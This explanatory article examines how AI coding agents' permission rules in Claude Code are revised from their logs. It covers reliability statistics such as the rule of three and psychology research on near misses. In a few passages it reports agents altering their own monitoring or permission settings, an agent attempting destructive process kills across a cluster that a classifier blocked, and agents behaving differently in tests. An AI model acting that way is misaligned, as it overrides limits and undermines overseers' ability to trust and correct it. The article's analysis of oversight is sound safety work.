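# When an AI agent's track record changes the rules that bind it

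## How an agent's record comes to change its permissions

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions with tools, such as running commands or sending messages. Given a broken program, an agent opens the files, changes the code and runs the program again, whereas a chatbot replies with an explanation. Some of an agent's actions can destroy data or send it to the wrong place, so the people who run agents set permissions, which are rules about which actions an agent may take and whether a person must approve them first. Many permissions are kept in an allowlist, a list of actions the agent may take without asking. The software around the agent also keeps a log of its actions and whether they were approved or refused.

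People rarely leave an agent's permissions as they first set them. A user has reason to let an agent run a harmless command without asking once it has asked two hundred times, and to require approval again if the agent deletes the wrong folder. Each change in the rules also affects what the agent does next, and therefore its later record.

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has all of these parts in a simple form. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the program in Manual mode stops to ask for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's example is `npm test`, a command that runs a project's automated tests. The user can answer yes, no, or yes with a switch to auto mode, in which a second AI model (the classifier) reviews actions in the user's place. The fourth option, "Yes, and don't ask again", adds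 a line to a settings file, and the agent then runs the tests in that code repository without asking, including in later sessions.

In Claude Code, allow rules permit an action, ask rules force a prompt, and deny rules block the action. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. The program enforces these rules, rather than the AI model inside it, so an instruction to the model may change what it attempts but never what the program allows. An asterisk in a rule stands for any text. An allow rule for `git log *` covers only viewing a project's history, while `git *` covers every command of the version-control program git, including those that discard work.

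### The permission loop

A permission loop is the cycle in which a rule shapes behavior, the behavior enters the log, and someone uses the log to revise the rule. Suppose a rule requires the user to approve each test run. The agent proposes `npm test` and waits, and the log fills with test runs, all approved. The user looks at the log, or just remembers approving the runs, and puts the command on the allowlist. In the next cycle, the agent may run the tests far more often, and the log now includes runs that no person approved or rejected.

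An agent's log depends on the rule in force when it was recorded. A log made under a strict rule contains little about what the agent would do with more freedom, while a loose rule produces more actions but fewer human judgments of them. Loosening a rule on the basis of a log therefore means predicting how the agent will behave under the new rule from what it did under the old one.

### A worked example: /fewer-permission-prompts

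Anthropic's Claude Code has a command, `/fewer-permission-prompts`, that changes an agent's permissions based on its record. According to Anthropic's *Commands*, the reference list for Claude Code, the command scans the user's transcripts (the stored logs of past sessions) for common read-only calls, then adds a prioritized allowlist to the project's settings file. The calls are either Bash calls, which are commands of the kind a programmer types in a terminal, or MCP calls, which go to outside tools connected through the Model Context Protocol standard. Anthropic's *Changelog* dates the command's release to 16 April 2026, under the name `/less-permission-prompts`.

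The details of the procedure come from a user, Masaoka (2026), who ran it and described each step in *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve*. Masaoka works at Classmethod, a Japanese firm that resells Anthropic's products. Anthropic's documentation confirms the outline but gives none of the numbers.

| Step | Masaoka's account | Anthropic's documentation |
|---|---|---|
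| Read the log | Up to 50 of the most recent sessions, across all of the user's projects | Transcripts; no number of sessions |
| Count | Bash and MCP calls | The same two types |
| Filter | Keep read-only calls; drop those that already run without a prompt and those that could run arbitrary code | Read-only calls; no word on other exclusions |
| Select | Up to 20 items that appear three or more times, most frequent first | "Common" calls, "prioritized"; no thresholds |
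| Revise | Merge the items into `.claude/settings.json` in the project | The same file |

On Masaoka's machine, the scan covered 565 Bash calls and 52 MCP calls and produced four new rules. All four allow lookups in technical documentation, two on a server called Context7 and two on one run by Amazon's cloud business. None of them covers a Bash command. The frequent ones, such as `grep` and `ls`, which search and list files, already run without a prompt. The scan also skipped `python3` and `docker exec`, which can run any program, and `mkdir` and `rm`, which create directories and delete files. It left existing deny and ask rules unchanged.

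Four rules out of 617 calls is a cautious result, almost entirely because of the filter. The frequency of a call indicates that a rule would save clicks, not whether the call is harmful, and no step in the procedure examines what a call led to. Safety therefore depends on correctly judging that a call is read-only, which can be difficult. The `find` command, for example, searches for files, but with certain options it also deletes them or runs other programs on them. A day after the new command appeared, Anthropic released a version in which saved allow rules for `find` no longer approved those options, so the same text in users' settings files now permitted less. Even a call that only looks up information can carry risk, since a query to an outside server discloses its wording.

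The revision can also affect projects and people that the evidence didn't come from. The command gathers calls from all of a user's projects and writes the rule into one of them, so a tool that proved useful in a hobby project can gain a standing permission in a company's code. Teams commonly share the file it writes to through version control, so one person's habits can loosen the rules for colleagues. Anthropic limits this spread by having Claude Code apply a project's allow rules only after each user accepts that folder's trust dialog, which lists the rules.

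The cut-offs don't follow from any theory of risk either. A similar tool by another developer, skills.sh's *claude permissions optimizer*, reads the last 500 sessions or the last 30 days, whichever is less, and requires five uses rather than the first tool's three. It then sorts the candidates into safe, dangerous and in need of review. The timing of revisions is also a matter of convenience. Masaoka suggests running the command periodically, whenever the prompts become annoying.

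### The same log can widen a rule or narrow it

Tools of this sort are older than AI agents. SELinux, a security system for the Linux operating system, blocks any operation that its policy does not allow and logs the refusal. According to its manual page, the program *audit2allow* generates policy rules from logs of denied operations. The worked example in Red Hat's *Allowing Access* uses a refusal logged in November 2008 as input.

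A refusal may mean that the policy was too strict for a legitimate program or that it stopped an intruder, and the log entry can look the same in both cases. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, therefore has administrators analyze the denial first, then try corrected file labels and ready-made policy switches, and generate a new rule with *audit2allow* only if those fail. The manual text in LinuxReviews' *audit2why* also includes a warning to act on the output with care. One option of *audit2allow* produces a "dontaudit" rule, which leaves the refusal in force but stops the logging of it, so anyone who reads the log later has less information.

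In Claude Code's auto mode, the program records each action that the classifier blocks. Anthropic's *auto mode config* explains how to turn such a record into an allow rule or an entry that marks a destination as trusted. According to Anthropic, repeated denials for the same destination usually mean that the classifier is missing context. That is plausible if the destination is a company's own file server. But an agent that kept trying to send data somewhere it did not belong would produce the same record, and only a person who knows the destination can tell the two cases apart.

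In cloud computing, companies mostly use logs to reduce permissions rather than expand them. Administrators may grant a user or program more access than it needs, so AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* reads the activity log for a chosen range of dates and drafts a policy containing only the permissions actually used. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and IAM is its system for managing access.) In 2024 the company added recommendations for unused access, including links for deleting idle roles, keys and passwords, and a proposed narrower policy for roles that use only some of their permissions (AWS, 2024).

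With this method, a permission that someone needs once a year, for instance to restore a backup, looks unnecessary in a three-month log. A policy fitted to past use also permits whatever was done before, including actions that nobody should have taken. Even so, the comparison with `/fewer-permission-prompts` shows that using a log doesn't have to loosen the rules. The owner can use it to remove allowlist entries that the agent has stopped using, rather than only to add entries that prevent nuisance prompts.

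Some tools can both expand and restrict an agent's permissions. Apache Magpie's *permission-audit* checks Claude Code allowlists for entries that effectively allow the agent to run anything, such as `python3 *`. According to its documentation, such entries build up when a user adds one "just for this session" and forgets it. The tool can remove these entries and add narrow read-only ones. Within Magpie's setup routine, it makes these changes only after the operator has confirmed the exact list. Anthropic's own `/auto-mode-setup` drafts trusted entries from the hosts and command names in recent sessions. Once the user has accepted the draft, it offers to remove allow rules that approve destructive commands.

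### Levels of the loop and authors of a revision

The examples so far mostly concern a user's allowlist, where one turn of the loop can take seconds and the damage from a bad revision often stays on one machine or in one project. An organization runs a slower loop over its deployment policy. In Claude Code, administrators can issue managed settings that employees cannot override, including one that makes the organization the only source of permission rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the health company Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. The AI developer's safety framework, its published policy on which safeguards it applies at which level of capability, sits above both. The developer revises it using evidence from test results, incident reports and months of deployment, and one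 revision affects every customer.

Employees cannot override a deny rule in the organization's managed settings. The classifier in auto mode also accepts softer prohibitions written in ordinary prose, but an employee's own allow entry can override the organization's entry there. Anthropic tells administrators to use deny rules for anything that must never run.

At any level, a person, an automatic process or the agent itself may make the revision. A user who selects "don't ask again" is revising a rule, perhaps in a hurry. AWS's *Dynamically generate an IAM policy with IAM Access Analyzer* describes a workflow that automatically produces an up-to-date policy for a role from the actions currently performed in the account, within allow and deny rules that people have set beforehand.

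With `/fewer-permission-prompts`, the agent comes close to writing its own rules. Anthropic classes the command as a skill, meaning a prompt given to Claude, whereas most Claude Code commands run fixed code. The model whose actions fill the log therefore also reads the log and drafts the rules. It is a little unclear how much a person contributes, because the April release notes used the verb "propose" for what the command does with an allowlist, while the current entry uses "add". According to a third-party guide, *fewer-permission-prompts*, the command writes to the settings file only after the user confirms, and it can also start by itself when a user complains about prompts.

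Changing an agent's permissions because of its record is different from the agent rewriting its own rules without being asked. Agents have altered their own monitoring. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists changes to the agent's own permission configuration among the actions that auto mode's classifier blocks by default, in the same group as disabling logs. The classifier also ignores any auto mode settings stored in a code repository, because a downloaded project or a build step could otherwise add its own allow rules there.

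### The case for learning from use

The first reason to revise an agent's rules after deployment is that rules written beforehand are guesses. By default, Claude Code's classifier trusts only the current working folder and the repository's own remote copies, so it blocks the agent from pushing code to the same company's other repositories. Anthropic could not have listed every company's servers in advance, so it recommends starting with the defaults, adding the main internal services, and filling in the rest as blocks come up. AWS starts from the opposite error, in which an administrator grants too much. In both cases the log contains facts that the rule's author lacked.

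Needless prompts also cause approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows from approving many routine requests. Anthropic measured something close to it in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the result in support of a change to its own product. But the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the setting was the same at the start. If attention does run out this way, approving a request to list files leaves a user less attentive to a later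 request to delete them.

The same finding weakens the evidence the loop relies on. If people approve nearly everything after the fiftieth prompt, a log full of approvals does not show that anyone judged the actions safe. Anthropic found a small version of this problem in its classifier. In an early test, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but treated an earlier statement or approval as consent. `/fewer-permission-prompts` partly avoids this problem because it counts calls and filters them by type, and does not treat past approval as proof of safety.

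### From a clean record to a looser rule

Several terms from safety research describe how a loop goes wrong. One is a quiet period, a stretch of operation in which no incident was recorded. For example, an agent has had a quiet period if it has updated a customer database every night for six weeks with no entry in the incident log. Every update may have been correct, or some records may be wrong and no customer has complained yet.

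A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, can support either loosening or tightening an agent's permissions. In a long session inside Anthropic, Claude attempted to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have cut off training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. An observer could conclude that the safeguard works and the agent can have more freedom, or that the agent will attempt such things and needs less. How the permissions change depends on which conclusion the person revising them draws.

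Normalization of deviance occurs when people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because it has repeatedly caused no disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A software team might start with a rule that a person reads every change an agent makes before it goes live. Someone skips the reading for a one-line correction, and nothing breaks. A few months later the team skips it for every change under a hundred lines, and new members learn this as the rule.

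Permissions in Claude Code work like a ratchet, in that they are easy to grant but hard to take back. The permission prompt offers "don't ask again" when the user wants to get on with the work. To take the permission back, the user has to open a separate dialog, find the rule and remove it, and the prompt that might have reminded them to do so no longer appears. Tools such as *permission-audit* exist because few people do this unprompted.

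A conservative loop loosens permissions only on sufficient evidence and tightens them promptly at warning signs. A team using one might let an agent publish to a test server without asking for approval after people had actually checked several hundred of its publications, then require approval again the day the agent first picked the wrong server. Claude Code's auto mode has tightening built in, and goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session. Loosening is harder to build because somebody has to decide how much trouble-free operation is enough.

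## Statistics: what a period without incidents can show

The length of an agent's incident-free record puts an upper limit on how often it causes harm. The limit is easy to calculate and usually higher than people expect. It depends on several assumptions, and loosening a rule tends to make them false.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every action of an agent has the same small probability p of causing harm, and that the outcome of one action does not affect the next. One action is then harmless with probability 1 − p, and n actions in a row are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run of n actions would occur only 5% of the time:

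(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The equation therefore reduces to np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients, at a time when some surgeons were claiming no deaths from keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out, with 95% confidence, only death rates above about 3%.

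If an agent has 10,000 recorded actions, none of them harmful, the bound is 3 in 10,000. At 1,000 actions a day, the record covers ten days, and the bound equals 0.3 harmful actions a day, or one every three or four days. An agent that caused harm that often on average would still have about a 5% chance of causing none in ten days.

For 95% confidence, the period without incidents has to be three times as long as the average time between incidents that a team wants to claim. A team that wants to say "less than one harmful action a year" therefore needs three years without one, at the same pace of work. The factor rises to 4.6 for 99% confidence and falls to 0.7 for 50%, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components.

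An agent with this record may be far safer than the bound. As Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 95% confidence in a bound means that if the true failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. Saying that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound is a different claim, and it requires a prior, which describes how likely the various rates seemed before anyone looked at the record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using such bounds as cautious estimates in later calculations, arguing that it is better to be "candid than conservative". A team that uses 3 in 10,000 as the expected rate in a cost calculation may refuse a permission that its other evidence supports.

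### Unnoticed harm and single incidents

The calculation so far assumes that somebody notices every harmful action. If monitoring and review notice only a share d of them, the detection rate, then each action produces a recorded incident with probability pd. Putting pd in place of p in the derivation gives

p ≈ 3/(nd)

If checks detect half of all harmful actions, a record of 10,000 actions with no detected harm is consistent with a rate of up to 6 harmful actions in 10,000. If they detect a tenth, the bound rises to 30 in 10,000. If approval prompts were the only check, and users refused 13.6% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, the bound would be about 22 in 10,000. That is two harmful actions a day for the agent in the example. At the 5% refusal rate the testers showed late in sessions, it would be six a day.

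Nobody can calculate the detection rate from the log alone, because missed harmful actions look like ordinary ones. Anthropic could measure it because the experimenters had planted the dangerous command and knew where it was. The rate also varies over time. If customers take a month to complain about a wrong record, errors from the last month of a quiet period may not have been reported yet. Loosening a rule can also lower the rate directly. Suppose a company removes an approval step and detection falls from one half to one tenth. The agent is as harmful as before, but the number of recorded incidents drops by four fifths, and the next person to review its permissions sees a better record.

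For a record with one harmful action, the bound is about 4.74/n. The derivation is the same, except that it uses the probability of at most one event instead of the probability of none. If m is the expected number of events, solving e⁻ᵐ(1 + m) = 0.05 gives m ≈ 4.74. (Tables such as McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* show 3.69 for no events and 5.57 for one, because they leave 2.5% at each end of the range instead of 5% at the top.) One incident in 10,000 actions thus raises the bound from 3 to 4.74 in 10,000, and about 5,800 further clean actions bring it back to 3 in 10,000.

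That rather forgiving result depends on treating all failures as alike. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can fail by braking needlessly or by failing to brake. They calculated how many failure-free decisions would restore an assessor's confidence after a single failure, using the most pessimistic prior that fitted the assessor's stated knowledge. When the log recorded which kind of failure had occurred, the assessor could need about a thousand times as many failure-free decisions as when it recorded only "a failure". Under a weaker starting assumption, no number was enough. These are worst cases that the evidence cannot exclude, and they reveal little about what is likely. Still, an incident log that omits the type of error can make a recovery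 look much easier than it is, so an agent's log should distinguish errors such as a needless refusal and a deleted folder.

### Actions and conditions outside the record

A record supports a bound only for the kinds of action it contains. Ten thousand uses of `git log` without an incident give no bound for the other commands that a rule for `git *` would allow, because n is zero for those commands and 3/n is undefined. Most real records mix different kinds of action. If 9,900 of 10,000 actions read files and 100 change them, the bound is still about 3 in 10,000 for reading files, but it is 3 in 100 for changing them. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for machine-learning components in vehicles, likewise estimates a failure probability for each type of situation instead of one average.

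The conditions behind an agent's record matter as much as the commands in it. A record from a test project with small files and no colleagues may not carry over to the company's main system. The owner of one email agent found that its good behavior on a test inbox did not carry over. An agent that recognizes a test may also behave differently outside it.

The record also can't show whether the actions that people refused would have done harm. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, illustrates it with a lending company whose loan officers approved some applications and rejected others. The company had repayment data only for the approved applicants. It could therefore evaluate an AI system that was stricter than the officers, because it knew whether the borrowers the system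 would have rejected had repaid. It could not evaluate a more lenient system in the same way, because nobody had lent money to the extra applicants.

An agent's log is more useful for testing a stricter rule than a looser one. The owner can count the harmful and useful actions that a stricter rule would have stopped. But a looser rule would allow actions that people used to refuse, and the log contains no outcomes for those.

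The gap can be large. Suppose that people refused 200 of an agent's 10,000 requests and that the new rule would allow all of them. Any number of the 200 might have been harmful, so they alone could bring the harm rate under the new rule to 2%. The rule of three, applied to the approved requests, gives an upper limit of 0.03%. Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose 2025 paper D'Amour discusses, derive the exact limits of what can be inferred from such data. They find that a randomized trial of two live decision policies narrows the range, because people can observe some outcomes under each policy that they can't observe under the other.

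A safe stop does not show that braking was necessary, so engineers who test cars sometimes use the data from before the intervention to simulate what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad note that the answer then depends on the simulation. The equivalent for an agent is to run the refused command on a copy of the system, which works for a command that deletes a folder but less well for one that sends a message to a customer.

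### New models, correlated errors and severe harm

Replacing an agent's model restarts the count of actions without an incident. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a claim about reliability only if they used the same version of the software that the claim covers. If a company replaces the model every two months, an agent that performs 1,000 actions a day performs at most about 60,000 on each model. Even with no incidents, the upper bound on its rate of harmful actions never falls below one every 20 days.

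The new model is often an improvement on the old one, as people usually reply. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a way to estimate how much confidence a developer's earlier successes justify. If all n earlier products met a standard and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five good models, the chance that the sixth falls short is still one in seven. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that even a small repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that the only way to become confident in the repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards.

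The trend over many versions does provide some information. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted models of improving reliability to 51 months of records of human drivers taking over from Waymo's cars, during which the software kept changing. They suggest using the method to help plan tests. The current version still has to be tested, because a new version can be worse than the one before it even when the overall trend is improvement.

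Errors also come in clusters. Suppose that an agent performed its 10,000 actions in 50 sessions, and that a misunderstanding at the start of a session makes every later action in that session wrong. The record is then closer to 50 independent trials than to 10,000, and the bound is 6% of sessions. Repeating the same nightly job creates the same problem, because the two-hundredth success under identical conditions adds very little evidence to the first hundred.

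*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) had already adapted the conservative method to such data. In the 2026 study of cars, Salako and Muhammad compared an assessor who is certain that errors are independent with assessors who have some doubt. The certain assessor grew more confident with every clean decision, while the others' worst-case confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero. It fell because a long spell of easy conditions can produce a long clean run even in an unreliable system, and a doubtful assessor has to take that explanation more seriously as the run gets longer.

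Finally, the rule of three doesn't account for how serious a mistake is. After 10,000 clean actions, the bound of 3 in 10,000 is the same whether a mistake costs $10 or $1 million. That bound allows an expected loss of up to 0.3 cents per action in the first case and $300 in the second. The same record may therefore be enough to let an agent handle temporary files without asking, but give almost no reason to let it handle the customer database that way.

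### How much testing rare disasters require

Safety researchers faced the same problem with self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This calculation is the rule of three, with miles in place of actions. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

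It takes much less driving to assess the risk of milder events. Kalra and Paddock put the requirement at 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles and been in 11 crashes. An earlier study had found signs that the cars had fewer minor crashes than human drivers, but it could not draw conclusions about injuries or deaths.

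The figure of 275 million miles is also a minimum, because it applies only if no one dies. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing the difference reliably would take about 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, and recommended adding simulation and other tests. The regulation they proposed would write a permission loop into law, with regulators collecting evidence in pilot projects, reviewing it on a schedule and then changing the requirements.

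Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion for software in 1993. They started from the requirement that critical systems in airliners fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, and considered an observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failure. For this observer, the probability that the program will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for a thousand more. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would need a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years.

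Engineers know how they built a program, so they don't start from complete ignorance about its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but they show that a strong claim then depends heavily on what the observer believed before testing. To claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours after a thousand hours of testing, an observer must essentially have believed in the million hours at the start. Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem either, because frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. In one command and control system, testers had to run the program about twelve times as long to reduce its failure rate by a factor of just under four.

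Their solution is to design the surrounding system so that no single program has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant also needed separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, if a company can restore any file from a backup within minutes, a few weeks of operation can provide enough evidence to let an agent edit files.

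### Building confidence in steps

Companies commonly start small, wait, and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, defend this practice and calculate how far it can go. Strigini also co-wrote the 1993 argument, which the later paper does not retract. The later paper makes a smaller claim, about the chance of getting through a limited next period without a mishap rather than the lifetime failure rate.

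The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and updates it as evidence arrives. Few people can justify such a detailed prior. In the conservative version, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with those statements.

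Stepwise confidence requires a prior that includes a justified probability that the system's failure rate is zero, or so close to zero that it adds no noticeable risk over the period in question. The justification has to come from outside the operating record, for example from design checks, laboratory tests, simulation or experience with similar systems. The method assumes the worst about every other possibility, which is a fault rare enough to have caused no failure so far but common enough to cause one soon.

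Bishop and colleagues call the result a confidence horizon, the amount of further operation for which a given level of confidence holds. The table gives the prior probability of a zero failure rate that an assessor needs for different horizons.

| Further operation, as a multiple of clean operation so far | Prior needed for 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
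| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

An assessor who begins with even odds that the system is free of dangerous faults can be 95% confident of no incidents for a further period one fifth as long as the incident-free one. With a prior of 0.92, the further period is five times as long as the incident-free one. In the last row, the prior nearly equals the final confidence, so the record adds almost nothing. A strong prior can also reduce the road testing that cars need. Someone already 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than required would need 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

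The horizon is an amount of exposure, so a faster-growing fleet uses it up sooner. Suppose a company has run ten agents for two months without a mishap and its prior supports a factor of five. Its horizon is then 100 agent-months, which ten agents would use up in ten months and fifty agents in two. For a fleet that grows at a constant rate, a factor of five in exposure shrinks to 1.45 in calendar time. In another of the paper's examples, a manufacturer doubles production after five years, and the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 5.8.

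Bishop and colleagues require that the system and its use stay the same and that past tasks represent future ones. A summer of driving, for example, can't support conclusions about driving in winter. They accept independence as an approximation when mishaps are rare. A frequently updated system qualifies only if someone can show that each change leaves it at least as safe as before. Under these conditions, a clean record with one set of permissions can justify running more agents with the same permissions, but it doesn't support adding a new kind of action.

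The prior is the harder requirement. Bishop and colleagues find a zero failure rate plausible for a simple safety monitor on a vehicle in a mine or factory, but not in general for complex control systems that use machine learning. Expensive projects have also launched with badly misplaced confidence. The first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it, and early space shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly. For an agent, the best-supported priors probably concern limits that other software enforces, while trust in the model's judgment is much harder to quantify. If an agent has no password for the production database and no way to obtain one, there is good reason to think it will never delete the database, whatever the model attempts.

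The method works only for records without mishaps, so a single mishap removes all the confidence built up until then. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when an acceptably safe system should not yet have had a mishap. Over a long enough period, even an acceptably safe system will have a few by chance. The operator then needs a procedure that responds to the number of failures, as the switching rules in industrial inspection do.

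## Experiments: how people judge risk after near misses and repeated approvals

When people decide whether to loosen an agent's rules, they mostly go by how things have turned out so far, and few first calculate an upper bound on the harm rate. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgment for decades, more often with scenarios about hurricanes, space missions and gambles than about software. In many of their experiments, people who knew of an earlier near miss took more risk than people who didn't.

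### Near misses that pass for successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's mission succeeded in one version of the story, failed in another, and avoided failure only by chance in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from those of the manager whose mission failed. An engineer whose agent would have wiped a database if a password hadn't expired might likewise get the same review as one whose agent never touched the database.

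The ratings fit a wider pattern called outcome bias, in which people judge the same decision as better when it turns out well. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in 1988, in an experiment with only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 692 people, with the hypotheses and analysis plan published in advance. Each participant read about a man with a heart condition who could have a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed. All of them then rated the decision to operate.

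Participants rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success than after a failure, depending on whether the patient or the physician had made it. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating from the success group would be higher than one from the failure group 71% to 78% of the time. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count showed a difference of 0.64 standard deviations, although that estimate is imprecise. Telling reviewers to ignore outcomes is therefore unlikely to eliminate the effect.

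Dillon and Tinsley also ran an experiment in which they gave all participants the same data on past failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. The people who received the extra paragraph chose a riskier option because the situation felt less dangerous. They had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. So a user may correctly recall that an agent makes a serious mistake once in a thousand actions and still feel safer each time a mistake causes no harm.

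People can be right to feel safer after a good outcome, depending on what prevented the harm. A dangerous command stopped by a safeguard designed for the purpose is some evidence that the safeguard works, but if the command failed because a server happened to be down, nothing reliable stood in the way. A near miss of this second kind also weakens Bishop and colleagues' argument for expanding in steps, which requires a justified belief that the failure rate may be zero.

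### Two ways to read the same escape

Several of the later experiments were about hurricanes. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people with information about earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. The effect appeared both in the general population and among people with an interest in risk and natural disasters. In a second study about evacuation decisions, the researchers varied the stated probability of damage and still found a strong effect.

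Describing a near miss differently can reverse the effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people made riskier decisions when they interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and took more precautions when they interpreted it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for household evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise. In *Close encounters*, an article for a general audience, Dillon calls the first kind resilient near misses and the second kind vulnerable ones.

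These comparisons don't show whether a harmless near miss makes people bolder or a frightening one makes them more careful. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, added a group that knew of no near miss. People who read about a near miss without damage were less likely to protect themselves than this group, so the harmless near miss did make people bolder. They were also less likely to protect themselves than people who read about a near miss with vivid negative details. The harmless version raised people's general optimism but did not change their appetite for risk.

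Someone writing up an agent's near miss faces the same choice of wording. An accurate entry could read "Agent sent delete command to production database; login failed; no impact" or "Agent would have deleted the production database if its password had not expired the day before." The hurricane studies did not test incident logs, but they suggest that readers of the second entry would be quicker to tighten the agent's permissions. Adding the calculated risk to the first entry may not help much, since Dillon argues that facts about costs and probabilities may not be enough to make people act.

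How a near miss is judged also depends on who reads the log entry. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item scale, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures a person's general tendency to see near misses as signs of resilience or of vulnerability. Scores predicted how people responded to a near-miss disaster scenario. Two reviewers with the same log and the same instructions may therefore reach different decisions about an agent.

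The evidence is less settled on how often near misses reassure people outside the laboratory. An article on interpreting near misses from AIHA, an American association for workplace health professionals, calls the research "unequivocal" that they reassure far more often than they alarm. Farm-safety findings are more mixed. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* reviews earlier studies, some of which found that farmers were more cautious after a near miss, while others found that they saw a lower chance of severe injury and felt more in control. There is also some evidence that the caution fades with time. Pulling a hand out of a machine is a more vivid reminder of danger than reading "no impact" in a log.

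### Rare events in small samples

Most users of an agent have watched it work a few dozen times without even a near miss. The relevant research for them is on decisions from experience, in which people learn the odds from outcomes they see rather than from a written description.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, had 100 students choose between pairs of gambles for small real payoffs. Half the students read the amounts and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before making one choice that counted. Each student faced three of six problems, so each percentage in the table comes from 25 people. The table covers four of the problems, with amounts in points worth two cents each.

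| Riskier option | Alternative | Chose the riskier option after reading the odds | After sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

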